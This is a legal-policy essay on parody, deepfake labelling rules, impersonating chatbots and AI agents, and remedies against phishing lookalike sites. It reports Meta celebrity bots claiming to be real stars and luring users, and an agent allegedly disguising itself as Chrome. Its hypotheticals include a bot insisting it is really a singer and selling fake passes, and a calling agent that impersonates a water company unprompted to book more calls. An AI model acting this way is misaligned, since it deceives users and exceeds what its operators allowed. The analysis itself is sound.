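By contrast, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that resembles real people, places, organisations or events and would falsely appear authentic. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

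The duty is lighter for evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works. Their makers must still disclose that the content is artificial but, as Mondaq summarises it, only in a way that doesn't hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. This answers much of Mendez's complaint. A satirist could mention the AI in the opening titles or the credits, or put a small mark in a corner, instead of covering the picture.

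Much depends on the word "evidently". If Larkmere Water supplied a European town, the video of its chief executive in an overflowing bath would easily qualify for the lighter duty. The version in which she sits at a desk and calmly announces that the water is unsafe probably would not, so it would need a full, clear label from the moment a viewer first saw it. The lighter duty therefore covers the satirists whose viewers need a label least, which is a sensible way to protect the public but gives little help to deadpan satire.

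The duty does not cover purely personal, non-professional use, so a customer who mocks her water company as a hobby may not have to disclose anything, but Kohls, who earns his living from videos, would. Under the Act's wording, someone who reposts the finished clip has not used the AI system, so they do not have to restore a missing label. Musk's repost would therefore probably have been lawful under Article 50(4).

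A separate rule applies to AI-written text. People who publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The rule makes no special provision for satire, but a satirical newspaper with an editor would normally qualify for the exception. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds that media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures.

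A voluntary code of practice adds detail. Independent experts drew it up in a process that the European Commission coordinated, according to Garina's *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (2026). The Commission says the code covers the design and placement of labels, with specific arrangements for satirical works, and offers an optional icon in three variants. The Commission's own guidelines followed on 20 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have formally accepted the code as a way to show compliance.

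The icon shows viewers that a machine made the content but not whether the content is a joke, and no redesign can change that. A sincere campaign advertisement may need the same icon as a parody of it. In Techdirt's *Deepfakes stories*, Mike Masnick makes a related criticism of the hidden marks that AI companies now put in text, which he says reduce everything to whether someone used "AI at all". Kohls's word "PARODY" was shorter than YouTube's notice and much more informative.

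### What platforms ask for

In April 2025, X announced that parody, fan and commentary accounts must put a word such as "parody" or "fake" at the start of the account name, and must not use the same profile picture as their target. People used to put "parody" at the end of the name, where it was easy to miss because phones often cut long names short. X had also introduced a parody label that such accounts could display on their profiles and posts.

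These rules suit an account that continuously poses as a politician. They would not have covered the Harris video, because neither Kohls nor Musk was posing as Harris. X's separate ban on misleading manipulated media might have applied, and US senator Amy Klobuchar argued that Musk's post broke it.

Since 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic altered or synthetic content, such as a real person appearing to say something they did not say. Clearly unrealistic content, such as animation, is exempt. The notice usually appears in the video's description, and on the player for sensitive subjects such as elections. Meta asks users to disclose realistic AI-made video and audio on Facebook and Instagram, and adds an "AI info" label when it detects signs of AI in a file.

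A platform can require a label that an American state cannot, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies. The platform can also suddenly change the rule or misapply it, and a parodist has little recourse beyond the platform's appeals process.

### What people believe, with and without labels

The best-known figures on satire taken as fact come from Garrett, Bond and Poulsen (2019), in *Too Many People Think Satirical News Is Real*. Every two weeks for six months, they picked ten widely shared false political stories and asked a representative group of more than 800 Americans about the claims in them. Of the 23 false claims from The Babylon Bee, eight were each rated "definitely true" by at least 15% of Republicans. Democrats were more likely to believe claims from The Onion, and almost one in eight was certain that its invented claim about Kellyanne Conway, a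 White House adviser, was true.

The respondents judged claims without seeing the original page, so the survey can't show how many readers of The Babylon Bee misunderstand it. It comes closer to measuring what happens when a joke leaves its site and circulates as a rumour. That is more useful here because most people saw the Harris video in the same way.

The same team tested warnings on false stories. Labeling a story as satire reduced belief in it more reliably than warnings from fact-checkers or other users did. The label also made people less willing to share the story, which harms satirists who depend on shares and lends some support to the claim that labels hurt jokes.

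Labels about AI also work to some extent. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, showed misleading AI-made images to 7,579 Americans in two experiments. Some people saw a label about how the image was made, and others saw one about its potential to mislead. Every label reduced belief in the claim that went with the image, but labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

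A deepfake may still influence people who believe a label saying it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, ran three experiments with nearly 700 participants in total. People watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first received a warning that it was fake. Many who believed the warning still relied on the confession when they judged the person's guilt.

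This finding suggests that a label does not make a forged confession harmless. It applies less directly to parody. A satirist who makes a politician sound foolish wants viewers to think less of that politician, and persuading them through ridicule is legitimate as long as they know she never said the words. The danger is greatest when a fake invents a specific fact, such as a crime, and contains no joke that would make viewers doubt it.

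Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* tested eight large platforms by uploading a single AI-made video that contained a standard hidden marker of its origin. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description.

Missing labels can also mislead people. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) found in an experiment with more than 5,000 people that putting warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked ones seem more accurate. If most honest parodists label their work, a thief's unlabelled copy of a bank's website may look a little more genuine.

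Courts have had more trouble with this evidence than researchers have. In Hawaii, the state's expert testified that people remember deepfakes and that they spread too fast for corrections to work. The satirists' expert replied that the same is true of written falsehoods, and that crowd-sourced fact-checks reduce their spread. Minnesota relied on a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a professor who studies deception, but the judge excluded it because it cited an article that ChatGPT had invented.

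### The joke and the stranger

Satirists, including The Onion in its argument to the Supreme Court, say that a label destroys the moment in which the reader is half fooled. People who favour labels answer that the joke depends on knowledge that outsiders don't have. A voter who has never heard of Mr Reagan has no way to tell that a ten-second clip with the sound of Harris's voice is a comedian's work. Each argument is right about a different audience, since regular readers of The Babylon Bee need no label but people who receive its headlines third-hand may need one badly.

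How much a label costs the joke, and how many strangers it reaches, depends on where it is.

| Where the label is | Visible in a screenshot of the post? | Still there if someone uploads the file again? | Cost to the joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account name, as on X | Usually | No | Small |
| The video's title or description | Sometimes | No | Small |
| The platform's AI notice | Sometimes | Only if the next platform detects the AI | Small, but it doesn't identify the joke |
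| A small mark inside the picture | Yes | Yes, unless someone crops it out | Small |
| Large text for the whole video, as in California | Yes | Yes | Often fatal |
| An absurdity in the scene itself | Usually | Yes, unless someone cuts it out | None |

California's lawmakers had a good reason to require the label inside the picture, since anything outside it would have been lost when Musk shared the video, but they made the label too large. A small mark in the corner, like a television channel's logo, would have stayed with the video almost as reliably without hiding anything. If Kohls had put "Mr Reagan parody" there, many of Musk's viewers would have seen it.

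Parodists benefit from adding such a label even where the law doesn't require it. In Minnesota it may keep them outside the statute, and it helps keep reposters from misleading people by accident. It is also useful evidence of good intent in a trademark case, like the disclaimer on the Bad Spaniels packaging, or before a domain-name panel, provided it was there before the dispute.

The case for requiring the maker to add a label is weaker, and it gets weaker still as the joke becomes more obvious. Lawmakers who want a compulsory rule would do better to limit it to realistic fakes of specific conduct, let the maker choose the wording, and punish people who knowingly remove a label. Even that rule would face a difficult constitutional test in the United States.

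A label should not excuse the rest of what a copy does. If Leakmere's refund form had "This is a parody" in grey type in its footer, below the boxes for names and account numbers, that would be better evidence that the site's owner had prepared for a complaint than that she meant the site as a joke.

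## Chatbots and agents that speak as someone else

Everyone who watched the Harris video heard the same sentences, so a judge could watch it and decide whether a reasonable person would believe it. A chatbot writes different replies for each user, and its maker cannot read them in advance. One user may get a joke and another a sincere-sounding claim to be the celebrity it imitates. A court has to decide which replies to assess and who counts as their speaker.

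### Meta's celebrity chatbots

Ordinary users had used Meta's chatbot-building tool to make many of the celebrity bots that Reuters tested in August 2025. But a product leader in Meta's generative AI division had made at least three, including two "parody" versions of Taylor Swift. She had also built a bot of the racing driver Lewis Hamilton and several invented characters, such as "Lisa @ The Library". Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said she made them as part of product testing, but the public could use them. Counters on her bots showed more than 10 million interactions in total, of which the celebrity bots accounted for only part.

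When told that the tester was single, one of the "parody" Swift bots asked "Do you like blonde girls, Jeff?" and proposed that they write a love story. The Swift bots invited him to the singer's home in Nashville and to her tour bus. When testers asked for intimate pictures, bots of adult stars produced photorealistic images of the stars in bathtubs or lingerie. Users had also created publicly available bots of child celebrities. Stone said that Meta's tools should not have produced intimate images of the adults or any pictures of the children, and blamed the lingerie pictures on poor enforcement of Meta's rules.

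Those rules also ban "direct impersonation", but Stone said the celebrity characters were acceptable as long as Meta had labelled them as parodies. Some had no label. This policy treats a label as enough to make a character a parody, when a label can only point out differences that already exist between the character and the celebrity. A bot with Swift's name, face and supposed home address has very few, and the lines Reuters quoted contain little humour beyond a pun on her song "Love Story".

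Meta removed the employee's bots soon after Reuters began trying them. It deleted about a dozen bots, some with the label and some without, shortly before the story came out. Stone declined to comment on the removals.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, who runs the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, worried about stalkers, since obsessive fans may become attached to a bot that looks like a star and claims to be one. Users are also at risk. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported the death of a New Jersey man of 76 whose mind was impaired. A Meta chatbot had asked him to come and see it in New York, and he had a fatal fall on the journey. The bot was a variant of a persona that Meta had created with the celebrity Kendall Jenner, so a star's cooperation does not protect users.

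Meta had tried a different design in 2023, when it offered fictitious characters "played by" celebrities. The TikTok star Charli D'Amelio appeared as Coco, a "dance enthusiast". Fortune (2023) tested the characters and found that they often failed to recognise the brands their celebrities worked with, and sometimes insulted them. Even with these characters, Meta could not fully control what they wrote. But a user talking to Coco can tell from the name that this is a role, and the name is harder to overlook than the word "parody" on a profile.

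### Advice under real writers' names

A company can attribute words to someone without copying their face or voice. In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, which gave paying subscribers comments on their drafts under the names of well-known writers. According to the journalist Julia Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the software displayed the messages "finding experts to review your piece" and then "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin". Short comments, such as "Lead with personal stake", appeared under her name beside the user's text. Users who clicked on a comment saw that the suggestion was "inspired" by her.

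Other listed experts included Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the list also included fairly obscure academics, and that nobody on it appears to have given permission.

Angwin found out from another journalist's article on 9 March 2026. Two days later she sued Superhuman, the company that owns Grammarly, on behalf of herself and hundreds of others. The case is before Judge John Koeltl in New York, according to Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026).

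She relies mainly on likeness rights, including New York's Section 50, which the voice actors also used against Lovo. Under California's judge-made right, she has to show that Superhuman used her identity to its own advantage without her consent, and that this injured her. She says she lost control over her name and received no payment, and that a user who got a bad grade after following the advice might blame her. She does not have to prove that anyone was fooled, although she alleges that Superhuman designed the tool to make customers think the experts were involved.

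Superhuman's best defense is probably that it described the advice as "inspired" by the writers it named. Nobody owns a style of editing, and a writing manual may freely explain how Stephen King revises a chapter. That defense works for a general remark about King's methods, but much less well for a comment on a particular paragraph that Angwin never saw, because the comment attributes to her a judgement she did not make. Users also had to click on the advice to see that wording.

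Superhuman's case is nearly the reverse of Lovo's, which sold real voices under invented names. Neither company's product was a parody. A parody in which "Stephen Kling" advised every user to add a haunted car would remind people of King just as clearly, but nobody would think the advice was his.

### One conversation, reply by reply

Suppose a fan uses a platform's tool to make a bot called "Odile Marsh (parody)". Marsh is a singer who also sells perfume. The bot uses her photograph, and the platform shows advertisements beside the chat. Daniel, who likes her music, starts talking to the bot.

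The bot introduces itself to Daniel as Odile Marsh and says that her cat has fired her manager. Daniel laughs and asks whether this is a joke account. The bot says it is really her, and that her lawyers make her write "parody" on the profile to keep the crowds away. He tells her he has loved her since the first album, and the bot recommends her new perfume, with a link to a shop that has no connection to the real Marsh. When he asks if he could ever meet her, the bot says her concert company, Marsh Touring, will hold a backstage spot for him for $80.

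| Point in the chat | Trademark | Impersonation rules | Likeness rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The profile, before Daniel types | Weak claim, because of the label | Not met | Arguably met against the platform, which earns money beside her name and face |
| The cat joke | Weaker still | Not met | The defence is at its strongest, because the joke adds something new |
| "It is really me" | The label no longer prevents confusion | Believable, but a crime in California also needs a harmful purpose | The parody defence loses most of its force |
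| The perfume | Met: a false endorsement of goods | As before | Met against the fan too, if she earns from the link |
| The $80 | Met | The federal rule is met, because the bot poses as a business to get money | Met |

The federal impersonation rule applies only once Marsh Touring is mentioned, because it protects businesses and not individuals. Until then, Daniel could be badly deceived about Marsh herself without any breach of the rule. California's criminal law protects individuals, but the last reply is a crime only if some person meant the bot to take the money. If the model made the offer without being instructed to, it may be that nobody intended this.

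The fan could argue that "it is really me" is a line in a play. An Elvis impersonator in Las Vegas who tells a tourist that he is Elvis deceives nobody. The same is true of many role-playing bots, whose users know what they are talking to and would be annoyed if the character kept interrupting itself. But the tourist can see the wig and knows that Elvis is dead, while Daniel has only a photograph of Marsh and the bot's answers, and he asked because he wanted to know. A bot that dropped the character whenever someone seemed to be asking sincerely would keep the joke for everybody else. It would sometimes misjudge the question, but breaking character unnecessarily would hurt a comedian's act far less than a label that covers the screen.

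Daniel's chat may also be unusual. Suppose a million people talk to the bot, and 1% ask the same question and believe the answer. The bot has then deceived 10,000 people, but American courts tend to count a survey against the trademark owner when it shows less than 10% confusion. A test based on the share of people confused will miss a bot that deceives a small fraction of a very large audience. Rules against false statements work better here, because a regulator can act on the 10,000 conversations without asking what the other 990,000 people thought.

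### An agent that shops as its user

An AI agent can have its user's permission to act and still be accused of hiding that it is an agent. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser called Comet with an Assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person. Amazon also alleged that Comet disguised itself as Google's Chrome browser and that Perplexity ignored repeated warnings, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Perplexity replied that Amazon could not identify a single lost sale or unhappy customer in the eight months that Comet had operated freely.

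Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against intentionally accessing computers without authorisation. In March 2026 a trial judge barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's shop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge considered Amazon's refusal decisive, regardless of what its customers had allowed.

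Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit. At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" (Brittain, *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law*, Reuters). On 4 August the court lifted the ban without having to answer that question. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's central finding that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Because the customer uses the tool, the customer accesses Amazon. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary people who shop with an agent.

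On 10 September, the appeals court refused Amazon's latest request to reconsider its August ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit went back to the trial court.

The judges wrote that they were not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law. The law firm Bristows sees difficulties in the court's reasoning about who was in control, noting that the Assistant passed private account information to Perplexity's servers. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry association backing Amazon complained of "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for its agent's actions. EFF, a digital-rights group, had urged the court to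 treat the user as the one in control and called the outcome common sense. Eric Goldman, commenting below McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users. He thinks the provider will become the legal actor beyond some point that nobody has yet defined.

Whatever the outcome, the Assistant does not seem to have impersonated anyone. It bought things for the account holder, at her request and with her money, so Amazon was right about who its customer was and allegedly wrong only about whether she or a program was clicking. That can matter to a shop, for security and because, as Perplexity pointed out, agents don't look at its advertising. But it is a different complaint from Marsh's. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, so a shop may require agents to identify themselves and treat a disguise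 as a breach of contract by the customer. Goldman fears that if many websites did this, people would have to check whether they had permission before every visit.

The answer would change if the agent logged in to a stranger's account, because it would be posing as a real person without consent. It would also change if the agent wrote a review in the name of an invented buyer, because that would mislead other shoppers, though it would involve no real person's identity.

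### An agent that calls in a company's name

Suppose a plumbing firm near Larkmere uses an AI calling agent and tells it to book as many leak inspections as it can. After a week, the agent starts introducing itself as a caller from Larkmere Water without being told to, because people who hear that name book more often.

If a court extended the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to this case, it would treat the agent as a tool and the plumbing firm as the caller. The federal impersonation rule would have much the same result, since refunds under it do not depend on what the firm knew. The firm could not claim ignorance for long, because Larkmere's real staff would start getting questions about inspections they had never offered.

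A federal judge in California rejected that plea in *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), a case about fraudulent investment advertisements on Facebook. Meta responded to the claim that it should have spotted them by saying that software had done the review. Judge Richard Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not plead ignorance just because a program had done the first check. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, finds this superficial because the judge skipped the hard question of when a company knows what its software has detected. His criticism is reasonable for a platform that screens huge numbers of advertisements, but weaker for a plumbing firm that could have listened to five recorded calls.

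A satirist could use the same technology to phone people from "Larkmere's Department of Apologies". She would need to instruct the agent to make the joke clear early in the call and to drop it at once if someone asked whether the water was safe to drink. She cannot check every sentence before the public hears it, as the maker of a web page can, so those instructions are her best evidence of what she meant.

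### Whose intent matters

Four people or companies may have contributed to a chatbot's false statement, and a court can learn about their intent mostly from the choices each of them made.

| Who | What they chose | What would show a wish to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| The person chatting | The questions | Asking for a fake confession and then sending it to others |
| The persona's maker | The name, picture, label and instructions | An instruction never to admit being a machine |
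| The platform | Its rules, its advertisements, what it leaves online | Keeping a bot up after learning what it tells people |
| The model's provider | Training and general safeguards | Hard to show, since the same model serves a great many purposes |

The Ninth Circuit treated the person using the shopping agent as the actor, which made sense because she wanted the purchase. The same rule gives an absurd result for a celebrity bot. It would mean that Daniel, who typed the questions, impersonated Odile Marsh to himself. The actor has to be someone behind the bot.

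Responsibility for the bots that Meta's own employee built is fairly clear, because Meta's staff made the personas, its software wrote the replies and its platforms carried them. Stone's explanation that the bots were for product testing may account for why they existed, but not for why the test included millions of exchanges with the public. Responsibility for the user-made bots is harder to assign. A fan may have picked Swift's name and picture in good humour and never imagined that the bot would claim to be her. Meta did not write that claim either, but it built the system that did and set the rule that a label was enough.

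Only some of the claims depend on intent. Marsh can win on trademark or on California's judge-made right without proving that anyone meant harm, because those claims concern what the bot did with her name. Criminal charges and civil penalties require somebody who knew what was happening. Hinderaker's question therefore matters less in practice than it first appears to, since a court can look for the person who set the agent's goal, or who learned what it was doing and let it continue, without deciding what the agent itself knew or intended. Sometimes the court will find no such person, most often the first time a bot makes a false claim. In that case, an order to stop and a refund are suitable remedies, but prosecution is not. Whether the companies that supply the tools should have to prevent such claims is a separate question about duties.

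### Section 230 and the host's own model

Platforms that face claims over user content usually rely on Section 230, which covers only information that came from somebody else and does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating it. A fan wrote the Marsh bot's profile text, but the platform's model generated the statement "It is really me."

Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, told *The Washington Post* in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, "Section 230 will not be a defense", according to Reason. But GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI* reports that Jess Miers, a lawyer then at an industry group, argued that the law should protect tools like ChatGPT because their output depends entirely on what the user asks for. Her reasoning fits a user who requests an insulting poem about a neighbour fairly well, but it does not fit Daniel,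 who asked a question and received a falsehood he had not supplied.

American courts have begun to treat generating content differently from hosting it, most clearly in two rulings issued on the same day in March 2026. In *Bouck*, the plaintiffs said that Meta's advertising tool had used AI to write some of the false text and make some of the images that lured them into a share scam. Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. He reasoned that although the scammers had given the tool its theme, the wording it added "is still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, which involved the same kind of scam, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements that falsely showed them endorsing investments. Seeborg dismissed that case because the scammers alone had chosen to use the plaintiffs' likenesses, and Meta had only distributed the advertisements.

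In June Seeborg dismissed the *Bouck* case too, because a federal securities statute blocks this kind of claim under state law. As Goldman notes, the argument that got the plaintiffs past Section 230 also led to the dismissal. If Meta had made the false statements, then the suit was about false statements in selling securities. The statute would not block a singer's suit over a chatbot, so she could still use the March reasoning, although another trial judge is free to disagree with it.

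Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts these rulings with a 2024 decision that a platform keeps its immunity when it uses AI to moderate posts. It treats immunity for generative products as unsettled. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) also describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply this immunity to generative AI early in a case. A platform that cannot get a lawsuit dismissed early has to hand over documents, which may include the chats.

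The result would be uneven for Marsh. Section 230 has never blocked federal trademark claims, and appeals courts disagree about whether it blocks claims under state publicity laws. Where it applies, it probably protects the platform better for the name and photograph that the fan uploaded than for the replies the platform's own model wrote, though a user sees all of them on one screen. X also mixes users' posts with its own model's replies, since people there ask its chatbot Grok whether a viral video is real. Villanueva (2026) argues in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that the law looks less straightforward when one company both spreads a fake and offers to check it.

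Congress could settle whether AI companies have immunity for what their systems generate. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that they do not, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it, according to Fortune (2025).

Reason raises the possibility that a chatbot counts as a separate speaker, which would make its output somebody else's information and so protect the company. The statute makes this difficult, because the information has to come from another person or entity, and the Ninth Circuit recently called an AI agent a tool under a different law. The law professor Eugene Volokh objects on more practical grounds. When a website is immune for a user's lie, the victim can still try to sue the user, but if a company were immune for a falsehood its own model generated, the victim would have no recourse "against anyone".

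## How fast lookalikes are made and how fast the law removes them

For fake toll-payment pages, the speed and cost of a remedy matter more than the finer points of the law on confusion or parody. The person behind such a page is often abroad and anonymous, and may have a replacement ready before the first page comes down. A singer who objects to a chatbot, by contrast, can usually find out which company runs it.

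### Google's suit against a phishing kit

On 12 June 2026 Google sued a China-based group that it calls the Outsider Enterprise in a federal court in New York. Outsider rented out a phishing kit, ready-made software for putting up fake websites and collecting what people type into them. Rental started at $88 a week, according to CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses*. Google alleges the group gave customers step-by-step instructions for using Gemini, Google's AI model, and other AI tools to write code for pages about missed parcels, overdue tolls and parking fines. Buyers could put up fake bank, toll and delivery pages in minutes, according to Tom's Hardware's *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites*.

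Swift (2026) reports in *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products* that Google relies on trademark law and on RICO, a federal law against organised crime. Google does not know the defendants' real names.

Estimates of the harm vary widely. *Google Sues Phishing Ring Over Using AI To Build Scam Sites* (Atkins, 2026) puts the number of people defrauded at over 100,000. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* refers to hundreds of thousands of victims and losses "estimated in the millions". The FBI, which acted against Outsider at the same time, put the losses at $1.9 billion and traced nearly 3.9 million stolen credit cards to the group's websites. That is about $490 a card, close to the $500 minimum loss per stolen card in American sentencing guidelines, so the FBI may have used a formula to calculate its total instead of adding up known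 losses.

The number of sites depends on what people count. Google counted 9,000 fake websites and more than a million fraudulent URLs, which are full web addresses, including everything after the domain name. Swift's figure of more than 1.5 million fake websites probably also counts individual URLs. The security company Group-IB found over 100,000 phishing pages between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 550 a day. It also linked more than 10,000 domain names to the kit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages*. The domain count matters most here because domain-name panels and registrars act on domains, and one domain can hold any number of pages.

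None of these counts measures the share of pages that AI helped build. The kit came with 267 ready-made templates, so a customer could copy a well-known bank without using Gemini. Criminals could also work in bulk before AI tools were this good. The Justice Department says LabHost, a kit that police shut down in 2024, produced over 40,000 fake websites. AI probably matters most for targets too small to have a template, such as a regional water company.

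### What each remedy costs

The table compares the main ways to remove a lookalike site. The times are typical, and the costs exclude lawyers' and investigators' fees unless stated.

| Route | Cost to the complainant | Time | Yearly volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UDRP case | $1,500 at WIPO for one panellist and up to five names | About two months, sometimes three or more | 6,282 complaints at WIPO in 2025 |
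| WIPO's expedited track | At least the ordinary fee | One month | New in 2026 |
| Uniform Rapid Suspension | A few hundred dollars | About three weeks | Small |
| Court order | About $400 to file a federal lawsuit, plus heavy legal costs | Hours or days for a temporary order | Few lawsuits, but sometimes thousands of names in each |
| Complaint to a registrar or host | Free | Hours to weeks, with no guarantee | No central count |
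| Report to a platform | Free | Hours to weeks, with no guarantee | No central count |

The 6,282 complaints were a record for WIPO and include cases under national policies modelled on the UDRP. The total across all the major providers barely changed, from 8,244 disputes in 2024 to 8,236 in 2025, according to *WIPO Arbitration sets new record for domain name cases* by the Coordination Center for TLD RU, which manages Russia's .ru addresses. A flat total during a boom in phishing suggests that brand owners already deal with most fake sites in other ways.

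WIPO introduced the expedited track in early 2026 for urgent cases. Com Laude's *WIPO Updates the UDRP* explains that a dedicated team and a special roster of panellists handle the cases, that each case must involve a single registrant, and that both sides must reply promptly at every stage. The registrant still has the usual 20 days to respond, because ICANN's rules set that deadline and WIPO can't shorten it alone. This leaves about ten days for everything else. NIPC Branding (2026) adds that a case leaves the track if the registrant asks for three panellists. A satirist can therefore get more time and a wider range of views by asking for three, but would normally pay half of the larger fee, or $2,000 at WIPO's long-standing rates.

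Uniform Rapid Suspension (URS) is a cheaper procedure that ICANN created for the suffixes it began adding in 2013, such as .shop and .online. It is not available for .com. The complainant needs clear and convincing evidence and loses if there is a genuine dispute over whether the registrant acted in bad faith, which is good for parody. A successful complainant gets only a suspension, usually until the registration runs out, and then has to watch for someone else registering the name.

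Complaining to the registrar is the quickest free way to get a fake bank page taken down. Since 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registrars to act promptly when they have usable evidence that someone is using a domain for phishing. A trademark owner who objects to a parody site has no such evidence, and most registrars will suggest filing a UDRP complaint or suing. Platforms rely far more on software. On Android alone, Google's messaging defences intercept more than 10 billion malicious messages a month, a volume no panel or court could review.

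### One order for thousands of names

Court orders can work on a similar scale to the kits. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Google sued 25 unnamed defendants in November 2025 over Lighthouse, another Chinese phishing kit, which Google said had harmed more than a million people in 120 countries. Google said a temporary order effectively shut Lighthouse down within hours of the filing (The Next Web, *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini*).

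Google's lawyer gave more precise figures at a later hearing before Judge Victor Marrero. Inner City Press (2025) quotes the lawyer as saying that two servers and 2,100 of some 2,500 domains were down, which left about 400. Filing a separate UDRP complaint for each of those 2,100 domains would have cost over $3 million in fees and equaled a third of WIPO's caseload in its record year.

The judge heard only from Google. Its lawyer had served papers at 340 email addresses obtained from registrars, but had no other communication with the defendants. If a parody site had been on the list, nobody would have pointed it out. That risk is small when investigators trace every domain name to one kit's software, but much larger when they search for names that resemble a brand.

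Removal at this scale doesn't end the problem either. The FBI seized Outsider's main servers, about $100,000 and thousands of domains registered through American companies. By 3 September, less than twelve weeks later, Group-IB had found more than 700 new domains, or about 260 a month. If the earlier 10,000 domains were spread over the whole time since the kit began operating in July 2023, they had appeared at about 290 a month and the takedown made little difference to the rate. If they all dated from the six months in which Group-IB counted pages, the earlier rate was nearly 1,700 a month and the takedown cut it by more than four-fifths.

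### Deciding 10,000 lookalikes one by one

If the owners of the copied brands had filed a separate WIPO complaint for each of the 10,000 Outsider domains, the fees would have come to $15 million. The complaints would have needed 10,000 panels, about 1.6 times as many as WIPO's record year required. At their 2025 pace, all the major providers together would have needed nearly fifteen months to handle the cases. Split evenly among the roughly 300 panellists who wrote the decisions cited in WIPO's Overview, the work would have come to about 33 cases each, on top of their existing ones.

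A complaint may cover several domain names if one person controls them. WIPO's roughly 80,000 cases since 1999 involved about 143,000 names, an average of 1.8 per case. At that average, 10,000 names would require about 5,600 cases, which would cost about $8.4 million and equal nearly eleven months of WIPO's caseload. Grouping more names in each complaint would help, but a kit's customers are many people who register under false details, so a complainant would struggle to show that one person controls the names.

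Delay is a bigger obstacle than cost. If a fake bank page collects 20 passwords a day, it will have 600 by the end of an expedited case and 1,800 after three months. Even $15 million in fees is less than 1% of the FBI's loss estimate, although the companies that would pay the fees are seldom the cardholders and banks that bear those losses. Criminals spend much less, since one WIPO fee would pay for 17 weeks of the Outsider kit.

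Two months and $1,500 are reasonable for deciding whether someone may keep a single satirical site like brackenfordsucks.com, where a wrong decision does more harm than a slow one. The trouble comes from using the same process for lookalikes.

Registrars could reduce the number of lookalikes before anyone has to complain. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2025* recommends that they check customers' details at sign-up, vet anyone who wants to register domain names in bulk, and limit the speed of bulk registration. These rules would barely affect a satirist who buys one address, provided the checks did not make her name public.

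### The registrant who never answers

Most UDRP complaints go unanswered, mainly because most disputes involve obvious cybersquatting that the registrant could not defend, according to the *Final Report of the WIPO-ICA UDRP Review Project Team* (2025) from WIPO and the Internet Commerce Association (ICA). Someone running hundreds of fake pages also has little to gain from defending one of them.

Honest registrants miss complaints too. The notice comes with attachments from an organisation they have probably never heard of, and people are often told not to open attachments from strangers. Paper copies may go to an old address. The customer who mocks Brackenford Bank could easily mistake the emailed notice for phishing and delete it.

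Twenty days later, the panellist would have only the bank's side of the case. A registrant who fails to answer does not automatically lose, and the registrant of gdot.com kept his address without replying. But a parodist had her target in mind when she chose the address, so she needs to give evidence of a legitimate interest in it. If she says nothing, the panellist may see screenshots of the copied login box but not the headline. A name like brackenfordsucks.com would still help her because the criticism is in the address, whereas with brackenfordlockout.com she would depend much more on the explanation she failed to give.

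UDRP panellists sometimes accept a late response if they haven't yet decided the case. After the decision, the registrant's only option is to go to court within ten business days, and few people will do this to keep a parody site. Under the URS, a registrant who missed the deadline can file a response for up to six months after the notice of default and have an examiner look at the case afresh. The UDRP has no equivalent, even though it can take a name away permanently and the URS can only suspend it.

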